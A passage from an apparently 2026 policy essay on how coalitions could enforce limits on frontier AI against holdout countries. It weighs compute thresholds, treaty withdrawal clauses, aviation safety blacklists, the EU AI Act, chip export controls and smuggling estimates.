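The Secure Chips Agreement depends on frontier AI continuing to need vast numbers of new chips. Belfield acknowledges that the case for it would be much weaker if developers learned to train with far less compute or on scattered machines. He also argues that countries cannot usefully stockpile chips, because each generation goes out of date within a few years or even months. This is convincing for a country that wants to keep up with the leaders, but less so for one that wants a particular dangerous capability. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate,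 a holdout with access to the better methods could use a fixed stock of chips two years from now to do what would take nine times as many today.

Belfield's plan also assumes that the United States would lead. If the United States refused to join, the other four suppliers would have to withhold chips from the country whose companies design most of them. The United States has so far not joined even the non-binding calls for frontier testing.

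The US–China halt needs agreement between the two governments with the most to give up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither was worried enough to stop. They expect that if both governments became convinced, the two could probably bring in nearly everyone else, because most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with one or both of them. Small holdouts would then be a fairly manageable problem. But the draft offers little help to a coalition that has only one of the two, or neither.

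The proposal also assumes that members can find forbidden projects in countries that have not agreed to inspections. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and that one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy too, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. By their figures, 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, so a holdout could break the central limit with a facility that members might not notice. Members would have to rely on intelligence services, informants and a count of chips that had left factories.

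### Leaving when an outsider catches up

In case these measures fail, Finke recommends giving members a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice. Finke's scenario is that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training compute, but some countries outside the agreement can still develop frontier AI to some extent. If one of those countries approached the members' level, a member with no legal way to leave would have to break the agreement or fall behind.

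The notice period is about four months, the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke assumes a compute limit roughly equal to what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run, so an outsider with enough chips would still need to build a facility of that size. The notice period can be no longer than the shortest build because a member that gives notice when construction begins should be free to act by the time the facility opens. With 12 months' notice, the member could remain bound for eight months after the facility opened.

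Four months is fairly short but not unusual. In a set of 86 international agreements that Finke cites, it falls at the 28th percentile.

The calculation is sensitive to two of its assumptions. It counts time from the start of construction, so a member that learns of the project two months late has only two months left. It also assumes a limit high enough that an outsider needs an enormous facility to reach it. Under a lower limit, the outsider could build a smaller facility and probably finish it sooner. Scher and colleagues propose a much lower limit, which about 1,000 chips would be enough to reach. By Finke's method, the right notice period for their agreement might be only weeks.

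Finke wants a withdrawal clause that lets a departing member resume development and stay ahead of the outsider. Scher and colleagues want almost the opposite. They want a member to leave without the means to develop anything dangerous, which would make withdrawal useless as a response to a holdout. Under their proposal, members are supposed to stop the outsider instead of racing it. Which clause makes sense depends on whether the coalition can stop the outsider. Finke partly agrees, and would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

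Finke supports that exception by citing the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships. But a member could, by giving notice, end that treaty after a minimum term of around 14 years, and Japan eventually did so.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a closer precedent. It bound only the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), and the United States left in 2002, arguing in part that the treaty kept it from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states outside the agreement. The case supports Finke's view that members will want such an exit, but it also shows how easily they could misuse one, because the United States judged for itself how serious the threat was. A government that was tired of AI limits could cite a holdout's modest data centre as its reason for leaving. Finke rates the "extraordinary events"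 test low for both accuracy and verifiability, but keeps it because governments that cannot leave an agreement are less likely to join and more likely to cheat.

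## Can closing markets change a holdout's rules?

Governments already close their markets to companies from badly regulated countries, most routinely in civil aviation. If a country's aviation authority doesn't supervise its airlines properly, the EU can bar every airline that authority certifies, and the United States can stop those airlines from adding flights. The certification schemes proposed for AI would work similarly, so the aviation record gives some idea of how governments would respond.

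### How countries judge one another's aviation regulators

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each country certifies its own airlines, and other countries accept the certificates if they meet minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets those standards. Since 1999 it has also audited member states' aviation regulators, but not their airlines. The auditors check whether the country has aviation laws and detailed regulations, whether the regulator has trained staff and technical guidance, and whether it licenses airlines properly, keeps inspecting them and gets problems fixed. *Making a List* (Werfelman, 2009) reports that ICAO was then carrying out about 40 audits a year and planned to replace them with continuous monitoring.

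If a country's aviation regulator cannot do its job, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can issue a "significant safety concern", but it cannot make that country's government act on it, as the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019) points out. The pressure to act comes from countries that its airlines want to fly to.

The American programme dates from 1992. Two years earlier, an Avianca flight from Bogotá had run out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. Until then, according to a retired Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) official quoted by Werfelman, nobody had assessed whether other countries met ICAO's standards. The FAA now assesses a country when one of its airlines wants to fly to the United States, or wants an American airline to sell seats on its flights under the American airline's code. The FAA's *International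 Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) gives a country Category 1 if its authority meets ICAO standards and Category 2 if it doesn't. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and American airlines cannot put their codes on those airlines' flights. In the first round of assessments, two thirds of the authorities did not meet the standards.

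The FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021. By August 2022, Mexican airlines had lost about $460 million and 2.3 million passengers, according to a tourism-industry study reported in Aviación al Día's *Mexican airlines lost US$460 million* (2022). These figures are rough because they depend on how many flights the airlines would otherwise have added. The downgrade also hurt Mexican airlines with good safety records, which presumably gave them a reason to press their government for a better regulator. Mexico regained its Category 1 rating in September 2023.

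European governments first banned airlines separately. In 2005 some EU members banned a foreign airline while others still let it land, so it flew to the nearest open airports and bused its passengers across the border. Airlines from the banning countries also faced retaliation. After a series of fatal crashes that summer, the EU adopted Regulation 2111/2005, which created one list of banned airlines for the whole bloc.

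The European Commission can put a single airline on the list, or every airline a country certifies if that country's authority cannot or will not supervise them. It judges foreign airlines against ICAO's standards, so it asks only for what their governments have already accepted. An airline gets at least ten working days to reply in writing and can ask for a hearing before a committee of experts from the member states. In the list's first 12 years, the committee approved every proposal unanimously. A government facing a ban could therefore expect the EU to carry it out, so q in the earlier inequality was close to 1.

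Since 2014 foreign airlines have also needed a safety authorisation from the EU's aviation agency before they fly to the EU. This requirement moved the burden of proof to the airline. Under the list alone, the Commission had to show that an airline was unsafe.

### Who got off the list, and how long it took

The number of banned airlines has risen and fallen without a clear trend. It was 169 in November 2008 (Werfelman) and at least 233 a year later (European Commission, *On the application of Regulation (EC) N° 2111/2005*, 2010). It had fallen to 119 by June 2018 (International Airport Review, *European Commission removes all airlines from Indonesia from EU Air Safety List*, 2018) and was 129 in December 2024 (European Commission, *EU updates Air Safety List*, 2024). The June 2026 update left 154 airlines banned (Travel Tomorrow, 2026), down from 169 a year earlier (Passport News, *Partially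 Closed Skies*, 2026).

| Date | Banned airlines | Countries under a general ban |
|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | 169 | 9 |
| November 2009 | at least 233 | 15 |
| June 2018 | 119 | 15 |
| April 2019 | 120 | 16 |
| December 2024 | 129 | 15 |
| June 2026 | 154 | 16 |

The airline totals are a poor measure of progress because they depend heavily on how many small airlines a banned country certifies. The number of countries under a general ban is a better measure, and it was almost the same in 2026 as in 2009. Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Zambia have left the list, while Armenia, Libya and Nepal have joined it. Angola, which was on the list in 2008, remains on it.

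Countries that get off the EU's ban list usually take years. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, cleared seven of them over the following decade and released the rest in June 2018. By then, ICAO had raised Indonesia from 151st to 55th in its safety ranking, Airport Technology reported. Kyrgyzstan's airlines came off the list in June 2026, after almost twenty years. The country had cut its airlines from 21 to 8, according to Passport News. ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) reports that seven remained after the Kyrgyz aviation authority suspended five certificates to help end the ban. The authority therefore reformed partly by closing airlines it could not supervise.

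Between 2006 and June 2018, the airlines of seven countries got off the EU's list of banned airlines. Some countries on the original 2006 list were still there in 2019, and the Commission acknowledges that their bans had not led to ambitious reforms. A poor country whose airlines hardly fly to Europe loses little from a ban, and a working aviation authority is expensive, so staying on the list may well cost it less.

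The EU had 22 Russian airlines on its list in December 2024 and still had 22 in June 2026. The FAA has also downgraded Russia, according to AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating*. Neither step seems to have changed Russian policy. But they are a weak test, because Europe and the United States had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines over the war in Ukraine, which left little for the safety measures to restrict.

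### Did the bans make flying safer?

The Commission thinks so. In 2010 it called the list "a success story from every angle", and in 2019 it concluded that the threat of a ban pushes governments to supervise their airlines better. Its best example is Kazakhstan, where air safety stayed on the political agenda for years until reforms got the ban lifted. It also argues that the list works as a deterrent, because it has investigated many more airlines than it has banned. By the end of 2009 it had investigated over 400. But some of those airlines were presumably safe enough all along, so we can't tell from the number it didn't ban how many improved to avoid one.

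The evidence behind the 2019 evaluation comes mainly from people who run the system. Of the 103 valid responses to its survey, 71 came from EU institutions or member state governments and only 15 from aviation authorities elsewhere. The evaluation also included case studies of Kazakhstan, Mozambique and Zambia. The researchers chose countries whose bans had been lifted, so the studies can show how a ban might lead to reform but not how often it does.

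The evaluation has one measure over time, a ratio based on European inspections of foreign aircraft between landing and take-off. A higher ratio means more or worse faults. The average fell from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.65 in early 2018, but some of that fall could have happened without any airline becoming safer. Suppose eight airlines have a ratio of 1 and two have a ratio of 4, for an average of 1.6. If the EU bans the two worst, the average for those still landing drops to 1, even though no airline has repaired anything. The Commission says that airlines with poor standards have stayed away from Europe to avoid scrutiny, which would also lower the average.

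Few independent studies exist, and most address other questions. *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) found a relationship between countries' compliance with ICAO standards and their aviation deaths. This supports the standards, but the study did not test whether blacklists raise compliance. Deaths also varied with national income and population, and richer countries may be better at both complying and avoiding crashes. A convincing test of the blacklist would compare banned countries with similar ones that were not banned, and no well-known study has done this for accidents.

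The most striking independent result comes from a 2008 study of arms trafficking, Griffiths and Bromley's *Stemming destabilizing arms transfers*. It examined 172 cargo airlines affected by European safety measures. UN and other trafficking reports had named 80 of them, and 53 of those 80 had since lost their certificates or gone into liquidation. No earlier measure had disrupted this trade so much. The study has no comparison group, so some of these airlines might have failed anyway. Operators can also get around a ban. When Moldova withdrew the cargo airline Aerocom's certificate after European inspections, its aircraft moved to another Moldovan company's certificate, until that company lost its certificate too.

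I wouldn't conclude much from the total of 154 airlines, but the list keeps those airlines' own aircraft out of Europe.

Closing a market to a product protects people there from the first day, whether or not any government reforms. AI rules would provide much less of this protection, because a model can do harm even in countries that ban its sale.

### What the EU can do about a foreign AI model

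The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before launch. All providers must produce some documentation, though the Act exempts many open-weight models from parts of this requirement. The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce any risks found, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights does not exempt a company from these duties.

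The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, including by accessing its source code. If it finds a problem, it can ask the provider to fix it, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the market. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €200 million. Collecting the fine would be difficult if the company had no staff, bank account or property in the EU.

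These powers are too new to judge by their results. The duties on model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026, four months ago, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has meanwhile postponed other parts of the Act, but not the main duties on frontier models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in December 2027 and August 2028.

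Unlike the aviation rules, the Act's requirements cover the model and the company, not whether the company's home government regulates AI. A laboratory in a holdout can therefore keep its European customers by meeting European rules, even if its government changes nothing. The Act also exempts models used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and research on models before they reach the market. A laboratory that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally may have no obligations under the Act.

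### One model, three ways in

Suppose a company in a holdout trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, never evaluates it for dangerous capabilities, and then offers it to Europeans.

The company might start with a website and a phone app, which regulators could easily find because the company wants customers to find them. If it ignored an order to withdraw, regulators could turn to app stores and payment firms, which, unlike the company, have offices in Europe. EU product-safety law also lets national authorities have a website blocked as a last resort against a serious risk.

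Data protection authorities have already restricted a foreign AI developer's access to their markets. In January 2025 Italy's authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company had replied that European law didn't apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores that week. South Korea halted new downloads in February, and DeepSeek returned there in April after changing its privacy policy. The Korean case shows that closing a market can change what a company does, at least when the change is easy to make, but it did not require any change in Chinese law.

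Users can also get around a block. In 2023, OpenAI cut off Italian users for about four weeks after an order from the same Italian authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian developers' output fell by around half for two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing censorship rose. The holdout's company would lose most of its ordinary customers under a block like this, but the block would hardly delay someone who wanted the model for an attack.

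The company could instead sell access to other firms. A Spanish accounting program, for example, could send its customers' questions to the holdout's model and display the answers under its own name. Both customers and the regulator would see a Spanish product. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a firm that builds a model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution. The Spanish firm would then be responsible for the evaluations, but somebody would have to discover which model it uses.

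An inspector could ask for the firm's contracts and invoices, or check where its servers send data. Both methods fail if the firm buys access through a reseller in a third country that hides the model's origin. In March 2026 the American company behind the coding tool Cursor launched a model as its own. Users noticed an internal name pointing to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Cursor's maker then confirmed that it had built on Kimi. If the name had been hidden, it would have taken an inspection to find this out.

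Inspectors can also question the product and compare its answers with those of known models. LLMmap, a tool built by Dario Pasquini and colleagues, told 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after as few as eight questions. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published originals. Tests like these need a reference copy of the suspected model, or at least access to it. They are harder if the firm has retrained the model, and they may find nothing if the firm has used the model's answers to train a different one.

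Aviation has a similar but fairly harmless loophole. According to the European Commission, a banned airline may still serve Europe with an aircraft and crew leased from an airline in good standing, and the aircraft may even carry the banned airline's colours. Passengers still fly on a safe aircraft, whereas AI customers are more likely to get an unapproved model under a reputable name. Requiring firms to declare their models, with random tests and heavy penalties for lying, would probably keep most large companies honest. It would be much less effective against small firms that can close and reopen under another name.

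Finally, the company could publish the model's weights. Regulators would notice at once, but they could not undo it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. Anyone with an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second connection could download it in about 11 hours. The EU could order the main hosting sites to remove the file, but copies would remain on private computers and on sites outside its reach.

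A border rule could still limit commercial use. Running a model of that size well takes a server with several expensive chips, so most businesses would rent it from a cloud company, which regulators can easily identify and fine. But the rule has to cover cloud companies explicitly. In the same week that Italy acted against DeepSeek's app, Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model on its own cloud service. That might be acceptable to a regulator worried about where users' data went, since the data no longer had to go to China, but removing the app would not have helped a regulator worried about what the model could do.

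### Do large markets export their rules?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". In the 2020 book of that name, Bradford argues that companies often adopt EU standards everywhere because they cannot afford to lose the European market and find it cheaper to make one product than two. Governments may later copy the rules into their own law, partly because their exporters already follow them. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the argument to AI in 2022 and expected parts of the EU's AI rules to spread in both ways.

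The first step of the argument depends on a company's costs. Let R be its profit from the strict market before compliance, c the cost of following the rules there, w the extra cost of following them everywhere else, and s the cost of keeping a separate version for the strict market. The company stays in that market if

R > c + min(w, s)

and it follows the rules worldwide only if w is also less than s.

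In this example, R = 100, c = 30 and w = 40, in millions of euros a year. If the rule concerns what a chatbot may tell European users, a filter for those users might cost s = 5. The company stays in the European market because c + s = 35 is less than R, but users elsewhere get the unfiltered version. If the rule concerns how the company trains its model, a separate version requires a second training run, and s might be 200. The company then follows the rule everywhere, because that costs c + w = 70, while keeping separate versions would cost c + s = 230. If R were 60, the company would leave the European market and not follow the rule at all.

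Rules on training and testing should therefore spread to other countries more readily than rules on what a model may say. When a developer evaluates a model's safety for Europe, it learns about the same model that it sells in Brazil. But the developer can launch elsewhere first and bring the model to Europe months later, or never. An online service can turn away European users at very little cost, so it can leave more easily than a carmaker with European dealers and factories.

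Companies have withheld or delayed AI products in the EU. Google launched its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, two months after opening it to most of the world. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until 2025, blaming the EU's competition rules. Meta's licence for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models, which can interpret images, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. It still let Europeans use products that other firms had built with those models.

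Most of these were delays, and Google and Apple both eventually launched, which suggests that companies will do a good deal to comply in order to sell in Europe. But all the examples are companies that already earned large sums there. R is small for a laboratory that relies on state funding or military contracts.

Governments can also respond to a market rule with threats. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, that might face restrictions in retaliation for EU rules on American technology firms. The main reason the Commission gave for postponing parts of the AI Act was that technical standards were late. American pressure may also have contributed, but the timing alone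 cannot show how much.

Aviation offers a clearer example of retreat. From 2012 the EU required foreign airlines to pay for the carbon emissions of flights to and from Europe, including emissions outside European airspace. China forbade its airlines to take part, and the US Congress passed a law allowing the government to do the same. Within a year, the EU suspended the charge for these flights, and it has since applied the charge mainly to flights within Europe.

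At the time, the EU was also banning airlines from over a dozen countries on safety grounds, with little retaliation. Most of those countries were small or poor, and the Commission also credits its technical help to their regulators. The safety bans also had the advantage of enforcing standards that the banned countries had accepted when they joined ICAO, whereas the emissions charge was the EU's own rule. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the Chicago Convention, so a coalition that closed its markets today would also be enforcing its own rules.

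## Can a holdout be denied the chips it needs?

A laboratory that sells nothing abroad has no foreign market to lose, but it still has to get chips. Companies in a handful of countries make nearly all of the best ones, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. We therefore have four years of evidence on how chip controls affect a large and determined buyer. We can learn very little from it about whether the controls can persuade a government to adopt safety rules, because the United States has never offered to lift them in exchange.

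### Who makes an AI chip

One company designs the chip, another prints the design onto silicon with machines bought from a third, and a fourth supplies the memory. A coalition can deny a holdout chips by controlling just one of these steps, provided the holdout cannot replace it.

| Step | Main suppliers | What China has |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and other American companies, which also lead in design software | Huawei and several smaller designers |
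| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan, with Samsung and Intel as alternatives | SMIC, a few generations behind |
| Lithography machines | ASML in the Netherlands for the most advanced type; ASML and Nikon of Japan for the older type | Imported machines of the older type, and a prototype of the advanced one |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | CXMT, behind all three |

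China can replace foreign chip designs most easily. Huawei designs usable AI processors, and its main difficulty is getting them made. The hardest thing to replace is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC partly makes up for this by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine that could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

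High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Without it, a fast processor is idle much of the time. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, so even a Chinese foundry that matched TSMC would need another source.

Chinese foundries already own many foreign chip-making machines and use them to make AI chips, though fewer and worse chips than TSMC makes. Withholding new machines, spare parts and repairs would limit how fast their output grows. In April 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to align American and allied controls on chip-making equipment. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said that without foreign tools "China can't make their own chips", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Given the machines China already has, that is true of future supply at most.

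### How an American licence reaches a chip made in Taiwan

American export law covers some goods that have never been in the United States. Under the "foreign direct product rule", a chip made abroad needs an American licence if it is powerful enough and its maker used certain American technology or software, or equipment derived from them, as nearly every advanced foundry does.

Suppose TSMC makes an Nvidia processor, a Taiwanese firm builds it into a server, and a Malaysian company wants to resell the server to a buyer in Shenzhen. Every seller is foreign, but the resale still needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency. If the Malaysian company ships without one, the United States can fine it or cut it off from American technology. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote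 Access* (2026) notes that the rule for advanced chips now applies to shipments to any country.

This power weakens as the American share of a product shrinks. ASML's older lithography machines depend on much less American technology than TSMC's chips do, so Washington needed the Dutch government to restrict them under Dutch law. Japan and the Netherlands introduced licensing for chip-making equipment in 2023, months after the American controls. China's share of ASML's sales roughly doubled that year, as Chinese firms bought what they could while it was still legal. American investigators cannot search foreign warehouses on their own, so allied governments also have to do most of the enforcement.

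A control can also fail inside a supplier. TSMC discovered in 2024 that Huawei had ended up with processor dies, the cut pieces of silicon inside a chip, that TSMC had made, although American rules barred this. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies put the number at more than two million. BIS responded in January 2025 by making foundries presume that a powerful chip needs a licence unless they can show that it doesn't, and in November 2026 it narrowed the ways they can show this.

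### The diffusion rule and what replaced it

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, the UK, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could import advanced chips almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, could get practically none.

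All other countries, including India, Brazil, Switzerland and Poland, fell in between. Each could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s through 2027. Its government could double this limit by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security, and companies that met American security standards could apply for much more. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count against the limit. The rule also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but exempted open-weight models.

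Chip companies and many partner governments objected. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. It promised a replacement, but for the next eighteen months it mostly decided on sales buyer by buyer. In November 2025, for example, it approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

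It also reopened sales to China. A January 2026 rule allowed exports of Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The Chinese buyer had to screen its customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026). But that month the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill requiring licences for certain chips, despite White House opposition, Roll Call (2026) reported.

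The committee later released the licensing records. BIS approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The Pentagon lists both among companies it alleges have Chinese military backing.

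We don't know how many of these chips arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records are labeled "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would be around 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

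On 19 November 2026, a new BIS rule formally replaced most of the diffusion rule with two narrower controls. Exporters now need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Secretary considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal.

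The other control covers rented chips, to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Under the rule, data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

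The rule sets the threshold for "significant" at a total processing performance of 12 million. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The rule counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one, which makes it harder to split a large training run across several sites.

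### The San Francisco Declaration

In the same week, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology and supply chains with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

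The declaration grew out of Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that by June 2026 the initiative had 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and that critics called it non-binding and unfocused. The declaration's ten signatories do not include Taiwan or the Netherlands, the governments with most authority over TSMC and ASML. Singapore signed the declaration and within days became subject to the new American licence requirement, so a government considering joining would notice that signing did not earn Singapore an exemption.

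China's Foreign Ministry responded that AI is a common asset of humanity and that countries should not form exclusive blocs around it. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that separating China from global supply chains would raise costs for everybody and deprive other countries' companies of an important market. It also cites an Associated Press report that American controls had helped Chinese chipmakers grow.

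The last point is the most serious for anyone designing a coalition, because a ban on foreign chips gives domestic chipmakers a guaranteed market. Beijing added to that advantage in 2025 by discouraging Chinese companies from buying some of the weaker chips that Nvidia made for China. The complaint about exclusive blocs is fair if the group would exclude China whatever its policies, but it would be much weaker if any country that met a published safety standard could join.

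### Export controls on the models themselves

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, or giving any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it shut the models off for everyone (Kahn, 2026; Small Wars Journal, *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026).

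The US Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure "alignment" with American interests, Fortune reported.

The legal basis is shaky. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner within the United States as an export. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that a model's future answers do not exist yet, and that BIS has said potential access to something is not a release of it. The diffusion rule would have provided a firmer basis by putting model weights on the control list, but BIS has deleted that category. The government also did not publish the June order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations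 Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein concludes that Washington has enormous power over frontier models and no coherent framework for using it.

A coalition could use the same power to cut a holdout off from members' best models. The June episode suggests that it should restrict access by location or company, because a rule based on nationality also cuts off its own citizens and allies. Denying access would pressure a holdout's businesses but would not stop a laboratory there from training its own model.

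### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly. Prosecutions give only a minimum. In December 2025, the US Justice Department described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Johnson mentions reports linking a single company, Megaspeed, to $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

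If most of the chips that BIS has approved for China arrive, Chinese laboratories will have received more chips through American licensing than through smuggling. In six months, BIS approved about six times as many chips as Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate of the number smuggled into China in a year.

Renting was simpler and often legal. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on rented Nvidia servers and take the results home. The *Financial Times* reported later that year that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asia. There is no reliable public figure for the total. The November rule is too recent to have shown any effect. Because it depends on what the exporter knows, it gives customers a reason to hide their identity by using companies registered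 elsewhere.

Estimates of China's own output also vary widely. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while analysts at SemiAnalysis expected several times as many, partly because Huawei still had dies from TSMC. Chip counts overstate Huawei's position because each of its chips has less computing power than Nvidia's. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected in December 2025 that Huawei's production would amount to 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output would grow over that period, but Nvidia's would grow faster.

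### How far behind are Chinese models, and why?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. The estimate covers only released models, so it is wrong to the extent that laboratories in either country withhold better ones.

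In a joint statement published by the House Intelligence Committee (2026), the chairmen of two House committees credit export controls with strengthening the American lead. They also accuse China of getting around the controls through smuggling, remote access and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave some support for the first claim in 2024, when he said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and not a lack of money.

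But we can't tell from a seven-month gap what the controls achieved unless we know how many chips Chinese laboratories would have had without them. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as useful each year. The leaders' effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A laboratory with the same algorithms but a fifth of the chips is t years behind, where 12^t = 5, or about eight months.

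If the laboratory would have had twice as many chips without the controls, it would have been about four and a half months behind, so the controls account for a little over three months of the gap. If it could not have afforded more chips, the controls account for none of the gap. We would also need to separate the effects of money, staff, data and distillation, which also differ between the two countries.

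Timing makes before-and-after comparisons difficult too. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the first version of the controls. The US did not ban the H800 until October 2023, and buyers kept the ones they had. A study that treated October 2022 as the date China lost access to good chips would therefore mismeasure the controls' effect. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers by some months, given how much the developers' leaders complain about chips, but nobody has shown how many.

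### How few chips are enough?

Suppose a holdout wants to train a model with 10^24 FLOP, the most that Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second, but a training run typically uses only about 40% of that because chips wait for data and for one another. Each chip therefore contributes about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

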